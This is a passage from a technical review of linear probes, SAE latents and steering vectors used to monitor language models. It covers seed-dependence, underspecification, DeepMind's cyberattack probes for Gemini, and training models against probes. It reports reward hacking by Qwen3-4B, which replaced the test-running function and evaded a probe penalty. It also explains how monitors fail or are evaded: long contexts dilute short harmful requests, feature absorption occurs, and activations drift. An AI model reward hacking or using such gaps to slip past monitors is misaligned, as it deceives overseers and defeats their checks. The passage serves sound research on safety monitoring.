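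For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to it as the best probe was. The best truthfulness probes shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. The best sentiment probes steered about as well as the difference of means, although directions between the two did better in the main experiment.

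The gap can be much wider when a probe has no regularisation. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted linear regressions that predict people's birth years from activations in Llama 2 7B. To test a direction, they replaced one person's score along it with another person's and checked whether the model's prediction for the decade of birth changed to match. For comparison, they trained a direction specifically to make this replacement work.

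The unregularised probe fitted the birth years best, but its direction was 85 degrees from the comparison direction, and replacing scores along the probe's direction was no better than leaving them unchanged. A probe with an L2 term was 26 degrees from the comparison direction, and replacing scores along its direction roughly halved the error. However, the researchers had used this same replacement test to choose the strength of the L2 term.

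The reason lies in how regression distributes its weight. Along each principal axis of the activations, the weight is

w = c / (v + λ/n),

where *c* is the covariance between the activations and the target, *v* is the variance of the activations along the axis, *n* is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the L2 term. Without that term, an axis with a variance of 0.01 and an accidental covariance of 0.01 gets a weight of 1. An axis with a variance of 10 and a genuine covariance of 2 gets only 0.2. Setting λ/n to 1 changes the weights to about 0.01 and 0.18, so the genuine signal dominates.

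Testing the Llama probe on new people showed that it had overfitted, but held-out accuracy is not always a sufficient test. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, Emneby and colleagues found that an unregularised probe predicted its target well on held-out sequences but had almost no effect on the output. This example is extreme, because when they fitted the probe to every sequence of up to eight tokens, over 90% of its squared weight lay on an axis with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error. The probes in both experiments also predicted continuous quantities, whereas most safety probes separate two classes.

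Probes can sometimes gain causal influence while losing little accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting linear probes to selected subspaces improved their median steering performance by 17–118% across models and reduced detection accuracy by 3%.

### Steering vectors that differ but act alike

Steering experiments don't identify a unique direction either. A small steering vector *v* changes the model's logits, the numbers it converts into next-word probabilities, by approximately J*v*. The matrix J contains the sensitivity of each logit to each entry of the activation. If a vector *v₀* satisfies J*v₀* = 0, then

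J(*v* + *v₀*) = J*v* + J*v₀* = J*v*,

and *v* and *v* + *v₀* have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude from this that behaviour alone can't tell us which direction represents a concept.

The ambiguity affects a detector that uses a steering vector as its direction. Suppose a model's outputs depend only on the first two entries of an activation, and a detector uses the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) with a threshold of 2.5. The activation (4, 2, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. Setting the last entry to 0 lowers the score to 2.4, below the threshold, without changing the model's outputs.

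Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts. They compared its effect with the effect of the same vector plus a random perpendicular one, using classifiers to score the trait in the models' responses to 100 new prompts. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible.

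The average d over ten random vectors was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model. In another test with 50 random vectors, the average rose to 0.24–0.29 for sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama. Each difference of means had a cosine between −0.54 and 0.32 with the direction of greatest variation in the activations from the same prompts, but d never exceeded about 0.25.

These small effects are less striking than they seem. The random vectors had length one, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of the steering vectors they were added to. If a steering vector had a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one would turn it by less than 6 degrees, so a similar effect would be unsurprising. In the comparison with the direction of greatest variation, d would also be small if neither vector had much effect. In another experiment, with different types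 of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length to the steering vector changed the logits by 85–105% as much as the original steering had, so steering with and without the added vector clearly produced different outputs. Replacing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length changed the logits more, but it also moved the activation √2 times as far. Distance alone would make the added vector change the logits 0.71 times as much as the replacement. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen, but 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama, which distance alone doesn't explain.

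The theoretical argument also has a gap, because a model's vocabulary is usually larger than the number of entries in an activation, so J need not have an exact null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how little the activations vary along most directions, but a model could still be sensitive to a direction that is rarely active. The results do support the weaker claim that quite different vectors can produce similar average amounts of a trait, which is in line with what Braun found for prompt formats.

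Research on refusal gives stronger evidence that several directions can control one behaviour. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that affect whether a model refuses a request. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that affected refusal, as did combinations of them with non-negative weights, which form a cone. A detector aligned with one of these perpendicular directions would not register a shift along another.

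Perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, though not at the layer where they ablated the first. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, although the effect weakened with each additional direction. Because they optimised every direction for the same target responses, the directions may have more in common than the test suggests.

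The extracted direction also depends on the type of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 categories of refusal and reports typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, with several pairs close to perpendicular. Steering along the different directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

### Would a perfectly reproducible direction be safe?

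A direction is reproducible if another run of the extraction returns it. Reproducibility neither implies nor follows from robustness, which means that a detector's score keeps tracking the concept when the texts or the model change.

For instance, every seed could return the same early-layer truth probe, and that probe would still rank false negated statements above true ones. The meaning of a fixed direction can also change while a model is in use. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The weights don't change during the conversation, so rerunning the extraction on the original examples would not reveal the problem.

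Changing the weights creates another possibility. Suppose that the next layer multiplies an activation *a* by a weight matrix W. If we replace *a* with A*a*, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace W with WA⁻¹, the layer receives the same input as before:

WA⁻¹(A*a*) = W*a*.

Suppose A reverses the signs of the first two entries. The activation (4, 2, 5) becomes (−4, −2, 5), and its score along (0.6, 0.8, 0) falls from 4 to −4, but the model's outputs stay the same. The old and new directions could each be perfectly reproducible.

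Venkatesh and Kurapath give this argument for a simple layer. In a real transformer, many layers read from and add to the same activations, with normalisation steps in between, so fewer transformations preserve the outputs, and those that do require many weights to change together. The argument proves that a model's outputs don't determine where it represents a concept. Whether fine-tuning would produce such a change has to be tested.

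Ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, appears to rearrange some concepts. Ying and colleagues trained probes on other kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes had an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. The researchers trained new probes for each version, so the drop reflects a change in how the model represents sycophantic lies relative to other falsehoods, not just an outdated probe.

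A detector can also work well without a reproducible direction. Take the two SAEs described earlier, with unmatched latents at 0°, 120° and 240° in run A and at 60°, 180° and 300° in run B. If the concept lies at 0°, a detector can still combine the latents' activations *z*:

run A: z₀ − 0.5 z₁₂₀ − 0.5 z₂₄₀

run B: 0.5 z₆₀ − z₁₈₀ + 0.5 z₃₀₀.

If the SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly, both sums equal its component along 0°. The detector doesn't depend on the seed, even though the latents do.

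This may be possible with real SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder vectors, and it worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds, which is consistent with the overlap between their subspaces. An operator would still need labelled examples to find the right combination of latents. If fine-tuning moved the concept out of the plane, the detectors from run A and run B would both miss it.

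## Does seed-dependence weaken a monitor that nothing is trained against?

Seed-dependence weakens a fixed monitor mainly on inputs unlike those used to train and test it. On familiar inputs, an operator can measure each detector's errors and choose a good one, and no training process pushes the model towards behaviour that the detector misses. On unfamiliar inputs, detectors with equally good test results can give different answers, and the operator can't tell from those results which one is right.

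### What the training data leave open

Suppose that training with two seeds gives the directions (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6), and that the third entry of the activation is zero for every text in the training and test data. The two detectors then agree on the score of each of those texts. For example, both give 3.2 for the activation (4, 2, 0). But in a new kind of text, perhaps in another language, the third entry might be 5. A harmful text with the activation (4, 2, 5) scores 6.2 on the first detector and 0.2 on the second, so with a threshold of 2.5 only the first detector catches it. A harmless text with the activation (1, 2, 5) scores 3.8 on the first and −2.2 on the second, so only the first detector raises a false alarm.

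Logistic regression can leave such components unsettled because of the form of its gradient. With respect to the weights *w*, the gradient of the loss is the sum over the training examples of

(p − y) a,

where *y* is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest. Each step of plain gradient descent thus moves *w* by a combination of training activations. Any part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to all of those activations stays as it was. With 100 examples in 768 dimensions, there are at least 668 dimensions in which this happens.

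An L2 term shrinks the unsettled part to zero, so both seeds would return (1, 0, 0), which scores the two new texts at 4 and 1 and classifies them correctly. But this agreement comes from the L2 term, not the data. Both detectors would miss the concept if it appeared only in the third entry of the new texts.

Probes trained with different seeds can find nearly the same direction. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests probes for injection attacks on language-model agents, logistic-regression probes from three seeds had cosines of at least 0.998, and the standard deviation of their AUCs was at most 0.006 for every model. Changing the labelled examples can change the direction much more. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, ten toxicity probes, each trained on a different 500 examples from the same dataset, had an average cosine of only 0.25.

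### Underspecification

The general problem long predates activation monitoring. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They contrast this with failures that every run would share, such as a skin-cancer classifier learning to look for the surgical ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions, because the ink predicts cancer in the training images. In an underspecified problem, the data allow both good and bad solutions, and an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one training returns.

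D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

Copies with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions, the standard deviation of accuracy across copies was only 0.2 points, yet two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% for the ordinary photographs. A yes-or-no detector would disagree with its copies less often because it has fewer ways to be wrong. A probe on a frozen model also has far fewer weights to vary than a network trained from scratch.

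There is more direct evidence for language models. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, 2026) trained probes, which were small neural networks, on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether its answers were correct. They scored each probe by how well it ranked unreliable answers, where 1 is the best possible ranking and 0 is a random one. The table gives averages over five seeds on a set of science questions, with standard deviations in brackets.

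| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Top-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.62 (0.03) | 0.57 (0.03) |
| A mixture of other datasets | 0.51 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.12) |
| Datasets for a different task | 0.29 (0.10) | −0.02 (0.18) |

Probes trained with different seeds scored almost the same on familiar questions, but their scores diverged as the training data became less similar to the test. One top-layer probe trained on a different task scored −0.33, much worse than random. Still, changing the training data lowered scores more than an unlucky seed did. For the middle layer, the average fell by 0.33, more than three times the standard deviation between seeds. The choice of layer also mattered more than the results on familiar questions suggested.

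When Stacey and colleagues averaged the middle-layer results over three test datasets, the standard deviation across seeds for probes trained on a different task fell from 0.10 to 0.05. We would expect roughly this fall if the seeds varied about as much on each dataset and a seed's score on one dataset were unrelated to its scores on the others. A seed that does well on one unfamiliar dataset may therefore have no advantage on the next.

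### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The most detailed study of seeds in a production monitor is by Kramár and colleagues, who trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 texts, almost all short. The test data included jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of code. Neither kind of prompt appeared in the training data or in the validation data used to choose seeds and thresholds.

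The probes differed mainly in how they combined information from many tokens:

- The mean linear probe averages the scores of all the tokens.
- The moving-average probe uses a direction trained in the same way, but it keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and reports the highest value the average reaches.
- An MLP probe passes each activation through a small neural network before averaging.
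- An attention probe also starts with a small network, then takes a weighted average in which learned weights favour the most relevant tokens.
- MultiMax has several "heads", each with its own way of scoring tokens. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds them up.
- The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average for every window of ten tokens and reports the highest.

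Kramár and colleagues also searched through about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. The best design it found relies on both the highest and lowest values across the tokens.

They trained most of these designs from 100 seeds each and chose the seed with the lowest validation error. The first three columns of results below give the error on the test data, weighted to penalise false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The "typical seed" is the one with the median validation error. The last two columns are for the chosen seed.

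| Probe | Typical seed | Chosen seed | Best seed on test data | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
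| AlphaEvolve | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Kramár and colleagues report seed results for ten designs. Across these, choosing the seed by validation error lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only about 0.3 points for the median design. For the moving-average probe, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the typical one. Choosing the best seed with hindsight would have lowered the error by 2.1 points on average, so choosing by validation error achieved about a third of the possible gain. This slightly understates how well the method works, because the best seed on any test set is best partly by luck.

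The design of the probe mattered more than the seed. A typical rolling attention probe had less than half the error of a typical mean linear probe. However, the linear probes may have been at a disadvantage. On public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probes had a median AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the logistic regressions in an earlier study. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes.

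The first two rows of the table also show that sensitivity to the seed depends on how the detector uses the direction. Both probes learn their directions in the same way, but the seed strongly affects the probe that uses the peak score and hardly affects the one that averages over the whole text. This is probably because averaging smooths out odd scores on individual tokens, whereas a few such scores can determine the peak.

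Agreement between seeds doesn't show that a monitor is safe. The mean linear probe's seeds had almost identical test errors, yet the chosen one missed 99.1% of the long attacks. This probe averages scores across the whole text, so a long context can hide a short harmful request. For example, if the request has 100 tokens with an average score of 4, and the 900,000 tokens around it have an average score of −1, the average for the whole text is about −0.999. Changing the seed is unlikely to fix this. A new design solved most of the problem. Training an attention probe on long texts did too, reducing the share of missed attacks to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

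### What choosing the best seed can achieve

Choosing a seed by its validation results improves performance on new inputs only to the extent that the two are correlated. Suppose that across seeds, validation performance and performance on some new kind of input follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. The best of 100 seeds on the validation data will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average there. Its expected advantage on the new inputs is therefore

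2.5 × r standard deviations.

If *r* is 0.2, the expected advantage is half a standard deviation. The chosen seed's performance on the new inputs is still almost as uncertain as a random seed's, because the validation result explains only *r*², or 4%, of the variance. If *r* is zero, training 100 seeds and choosing the best gives no expected advantage on these inputs.

Correlations this low do occur. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from people's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each predictor used a different selection from groups of near-duplicates. The predictors were about equally accurate for the British population they were trained on, but their accuracy varied much more for people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy on the British data and accuracy on the other group was only 0.135. Selecting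 variants by a standard rule worked slightly better than selecting them at random on the British data, but no better on the other group. These predictors differed in their input variables, not their seeds, but training a probe involves a similar choice when several entries of an activation rise and fall together.

Kramár and colleagues account for variation between seeds in their confidence intervals. They resampled from the 100 seeds, chose the best on validation each time and recorded its test error. The rolling attention probe beat both linear probes in every resample, but beat the AlphaEvolve probe in only about half. The intervals estimate how much the result might change with another 100 seeds on the same test sets, but not how the chosen probe will perform on kinds of text missing from those sets.

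Adding more kinds of text to the validation data would make the choice better informed, as Kramár and colleagues suggest. An operator could also run detectors from several seeds on unlabelled traffic and inspect the texts they disagree on. This would reveal the disagreement between the two detectors in the first example as soon as texts with a large third entry arrived, but it would not reveal a failure that all the seeds share.

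### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, which uses a probe that takes little compute for most texts and a language model for the rest. The cascade treats a text as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one. If the score is in between, the language model decides.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to identify cyberattack requests, had a weighted test error of 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for the rolling attention probe. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The best combination of the two had a lower error than either alone and sent fewer than 10% of texts to Flash (Kramár and colleagues report 8% in one place and 3% in another). One version of the combination did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because most of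 the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers compared thresholds on the test data.

A cascade handles disagreements between seeds well when the scores are close to the threshold, because those texts go to the language model whichever seed the operator uses. It doesn't catch confident mistakes. In the first example, the harmful text scored 6.2 with one seed and 0.2 with the other. If only texts scoring between 1 and 4 go to the language model, the first detector flags this text and the second passes it, both without the language model checking it. To find such failures, an operator would also have to send the language model a sample of low-scoring texts.

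All of this concerns inputs that nobody has designed to fool the monitor. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that optimised inputs can defeat single probes, although the later version of their study also found that some probe architectures are more robust than others.

### Monitors that read one SAE latent

A monitor tied to one SAE latent has another weakness. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations sparsely, not to detect the operator's concept, so one run may represent the concept with a single latent while another splits it among several.

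Suppose that ordinary requests for help with cyberattacks have the activation (1, 0), and requests for malware have the activation (1, 1), with the second entry representing malware. Run A learns latents with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Run B learns (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). Both runs can reconstruct both activations exactly:

| Request | Run A's latent activations | Run B's latent activations |
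|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Malware, (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

The sparsity rule favours run B because it needs only one active latent for malware. But run B's "cyberattack" latent doesn't activate on any malware request. Researchers call this feature absorption because the malware latent has absorbed the "cyberattack" latent's role in these cases. If malware requests make up 10% of the attacks in a test set, a monitor using run B's "cyberattack" latent can catch 90% of attacks and still miss every malware request.

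Comparing the latents across seeds might not reveal the problem. The first latents in runs A and B have identical decoder vectors. Their encoder vectors could be (1, 0) and (1, −1), which are consistent with the activations in the table and have a cosine of 0.71, so the pair could pass even the test that Paulo and Belrose applied to both encoders and decoders. Checking the share of attacks caught in each category would reveal the problem, provided the operator has thought of the category. Replacing the latent's activation with a score along its decoder vector would fix this example, since (1, 1) has a score of 1 along (1, 0). In a real model, that score would also pick up other concepts with overlapping directions, which the encoder may have learned to ignore.

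Supervised probes can find information that no single SAE latent captures. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a linear probe that predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, although no SAE latent passed the researchers' validation criteria for that task. Those criteria test more than prediction, so the result doesn't directly compare the accuracy of probes and latents. A physics model may also organise its concepts differently from a language model.

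Researchers who use SAEs for detection in language models often combine many latents. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested detectors for spam and dishonesty. For each SAE probe, they selected the 1,024 latents whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression on them. They used so many because earlier work on more than 100 datasets had found that accuracy kept improving up to about 512 latents. A detector built this way can recover the malware cases in the example by giving weight to both of run B's latents.

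Such a detector may still fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an example with three concepts, two of which are active at a time. The training data pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even SAEs trained with the correct concept values as labels failed to reconstruct the missing combination. Sparse coding, which searches for the best sparse combination for each input separately instead of using a trained encoder, recovered all three concepts. Linear probes also failed on unseen combinations when the model represented more concepts than it had dimensions.

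## What happens when a model is trained against one direction?

A model trained against a probe sometimes drops the unwanted behaviour and sometimes continues it in a form the probe misses. The result depends on how the probe's score is used in training, how often the probe catches the behaviour, how much reward the model can earn honestly, and how far training lets the model move from its starting point. A probe that works well as a monitor can fail as a training signal, and a mediocre monitor can occasionally work as one.

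### Three ways to put a score into training

The most direct method adds the score to the loss and differentiates through the detector. With a linear score, this pushes every activation back along the direction equally hard. Some penalties use the probe's probability *p* instead, which gives a gradient with respect to the activation of

λ p(1 − p) w,

where *w* is the probe's weight vector. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. This penalty therefore pushes hardest on activations that the probe finds ambiguous, and hardly at all on those it classifies as toxic or dishonest with near certainty.

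Reinforcement learning uses the detector's score as part of a reward. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The detector can lower a response's reward, but the training algorithm receives only the resulting number.

The detector can also choose between responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training data consist of pairs with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The loss for each pair is

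−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the reference restrains the model. The detector only decides which response is y⁺. A pair with scores of 2.0 and 2.1 has the same effect as it would with scores of −5 and 9.

To compare these methods, let π(x) be the probability that the model writes text *x*, h(x) the activations it computes for that text, and R(x, h(x)) the reward. The average reward is

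J = Σ π(x) R(x, h(x)).

Changing the weights changes both π and h. By the product rule, and because ∇π = π∇log π,

∇J = E[R ∇log π(x)] + E[∇R(x, h(x))].

The term E[R ∇log π] changes which texts the model writes, while E[∇R] changes the activations for a given text. Standard policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, computes only E[R ∇log π]. It treats the reward as a number from outside the model, so it makes high-scoring texts more likely but doesn't directly push the activations for any fixed text. A differentiated penalty on a fixed set of training texts has a gradient of the form E[∇R], so it lowers the score of each text without directly making the text less likely.

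Suppose a model gives either an insult or a polite reply. The insult has a probability *p* of 0.5 and a score *s* of 4, the polite reply scores 0, and the reward is minus the score. The average reward is then −ps = −2. If one weight θ controls only *p*, through the logistic function, and another controls only *s*, the two parts of the gradient are

∂J/∂θ = −p(1 − p)s = −1,  ∂J/∂s = −p = −0.5.

A policy gradient uses only the −1, so the model insults people less often, but each insult still scores 4. Differentiating a penalty on a training text that contains the insult lowers *s*, and the model could end up insulting people just as often, with each insult scoring 0.

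| Use of the score | What training changes directly | How evasion can occur |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiated loss | Activations for the training texts | The concept's signal moves to other directions |
| Reward | Probabilities of the model's own responses | The model finds versions of the behaviour that score low |
| Preference pairs | Probabilities of the responses in the pairs | The chosen responses include versions that score low |

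### Why a reward can still move activations

In a real model, no weight controls only the text or only the score. The model computes its next-token probabilities from its activations, so an update that makes a response more likely usually changes the activations too. Suppose the log-odds of writing a low-scoring response are 2 − 0.5s, where *s* is the score at the previous token. Training that rewards this response can raise the log-odds by 1 by lowering *s* by 2, even though the objective doesn't explicitly reward a lower *s* for that text. The same change in the weights may also lower the scores of other texts.

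*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports such a shift. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems that allowed reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw to earn reward without doing the task. The model could pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but lost 3 points if a probe flagged it. The probe used a design that Kramár and colleagues had tested for Gemini, which has a small neural network before the score and so reads more than one direction. Its training examples came from datasets on deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, not from the programming task.

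Most of the ten runs learned to hack despite the penalty. To find out how, Wong and colleagues ran the probe on the responses twice, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. A low score on the original model's activations means the probe would have misclassified the text even before training. The difference between the two scores, which they call representation drift, isolates the effect of changes inside the model.

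The trained model first produced texts that the probe misread. Its activations began to score lower than the original model's only after hacking had become common. This drift eventually averaged −0.24 on the probe's scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). An ordinary reward penalty can therefore shift activations even though the gradient doesn't pass through the probe.

Drift increased with penalty strength, though the correlation was weak (0.24). In the harshest setting, the penalty rose in proportion to the score and carried twice the usual weight. The model degenerated in 40% of these runs, giving only wrong answers while its activations moved away from what the probe detected. Dropping flagged responses from training, instead of penalising them, eliminated the drift, but it didn't stop the model from learning hacks that the probe misclassified from the start, because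 responses containing these hacks stayed in the training data.

### Training against toxicity probes

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz compared training on preference pairs with training on a differentiated penalty. They used a version of Google's small Gemma-3-1B model without alignment training and prompted it to respond to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier labeled each response as toxic or not. The probes were L2-regularized logistic regressions on layer 20 activations, averaged over the response.

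For the preference experiment, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The researchers used a probe to pick the least toxic response as y⁺ and the most toxic as y⁻. When they used ten probes, they averaged the probes' probabilities. In a comparison run, they used the text classifier to choose the pairs instead.

For the differentiated penalty, they fine-tuned the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's probability to the loss. This imitates a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. When they used ten probes, they cycled through them, penalising one at a time.

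After training, Wehner and Fritz tested the training probes, two held-out probes and two retrained probes. The original probes had quite different directions because of their training examples, not their seeds.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC of training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
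| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning without penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning with ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses to 22–23% of the prompts. Preference training on pairs chosen using one probe reduced this to 14%, and held-out probes could still detect most of the remaining toxicity. These figures show no sign that the model learned to hide toxicity from that probe.

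The largest fall in held-out AUC came from the run that trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences gives the model an incentive to keep the features the probe reads, whereas training on a text classifier's preferences doesn't. But the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of texts, so any such incentive has to work through the choice of responses. Another possible explanation is that the text classifier both chose the pairs and judged the results. Training against it may have removed the responses it scored as clearly toxic and left borderline ones, which any probe would find harder to rank. Either way, a held-out probe's AUC can fall without training against probes, so attributing a fall to evasion requires a comparison run.

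The differentiated penalty had a small effect on both toxicity and detection. When the penalty used one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without a penalty. A retrained probe reached 0.973, so the information was still present, as in the earlier example of a flattened probe. The effect was much milder here, since the original probe still ranked most responses correctly.

AUC doesn't show whether the detector would still work with its old threshold. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless responses together. Every fine-tuning text was a toxic comment, so the model could reduce the penalty by shifting all activations in the same way, without learning to distinguish toxic text from harmless text. For example, if toxic responses score 3, 4 and 5 and harmless ones score 0, 1 and 2, a threshold of 2.5 separates them perfectly. If every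 score then falls by 3, the toxic responses score 0, 1 and 2 and the harmless ones score −3, −2 and −1. The AUC is still 1, but the old threshold misses every toxic response. An operator would need new labelled examples to reset the threshold, or might notice that scores on ordinary traffic had fallen.

Increasing the penalty did not make it effective. Wehner and Fritz raised λ from 1 to 1,000 with three ways of using ten probes. The share of toxic responses ranged from 32% to 42%, with no consistent trend, and a run without the penalty had 40%. Cycling through the probes gave the lowest average, 35%.

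These results are too noisy to settle how many probes to use. The researchers ran each condition with one training seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 14% and 15% is a single response. Even the fall from 23% to 14% is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two samples are independent. Another training seed might also change the rise in held-out AUC from 0.938 with one probe to 0.994 with ten. Under the differentiated penalty, ten probes did no better than one on held-out AUC. Toxicity is also an easy case because a classifier can recognise it in the text, which is often impossible for deception.

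### Scoring text on the original model

A developer can run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model in training. The reward then depends on h₀(x), the frozen copy's activations on the text. These don't change when the weights of the model in training change, so E[∇R] is zero. Changing its activations can improve that model's reward only if it also changes what the model writes. The model can still learn to write text that the probe scores incorrectly, and its activations can still drift for other reasons.

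Selecting among finished responses is the simplest use of this idea. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put a probe inside a reward model, a separate network that predicts which response people would prefer. The probe detected sycophancy in the reward model's activations, and the researchers subtracted its score *S* from the ordinary reward *R*:

new reward = R − λS.

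They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the ordinary reward across responses to the same prompt. For each of 300 poems, they generated up to 32 comments and kept the comment with the highest new reward. To measure sycophancy, they told the language model that the user liked or disliked the poem and had GPT-4 check whether its comments became more or less positive.

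Choosing from more responses made the comments more sycophantic under the ordinary reward and less sycophantic under the new one. GPT-4 judged the text without using the probe, so this is evidence that the behaviour changed and not just the score. But Papadatos and Freedman didn't train the model that wrote the comments. They tested whether strong selection favours responses that fool the probe, and with up to 32 responses to choose from, it mostly didn't. This provides little evidence about the effect of thousands of updates in a reinforcement-learning run.

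In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google chat model, to correct false claims in its own long answers. One probe locates factual claims and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model can keep it, retract it or correct it. Separate probes score retractions and corrections, and training multiplies the relevant score by ratings for legibility and relevance. The probes use attention to combine many activations, so none of them relies on a single direction.

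The researchers trained their probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with web search. They estimate that probe rewards cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with $344,000 for Gemini. During training, the probes used the original model's activations to score each correction.

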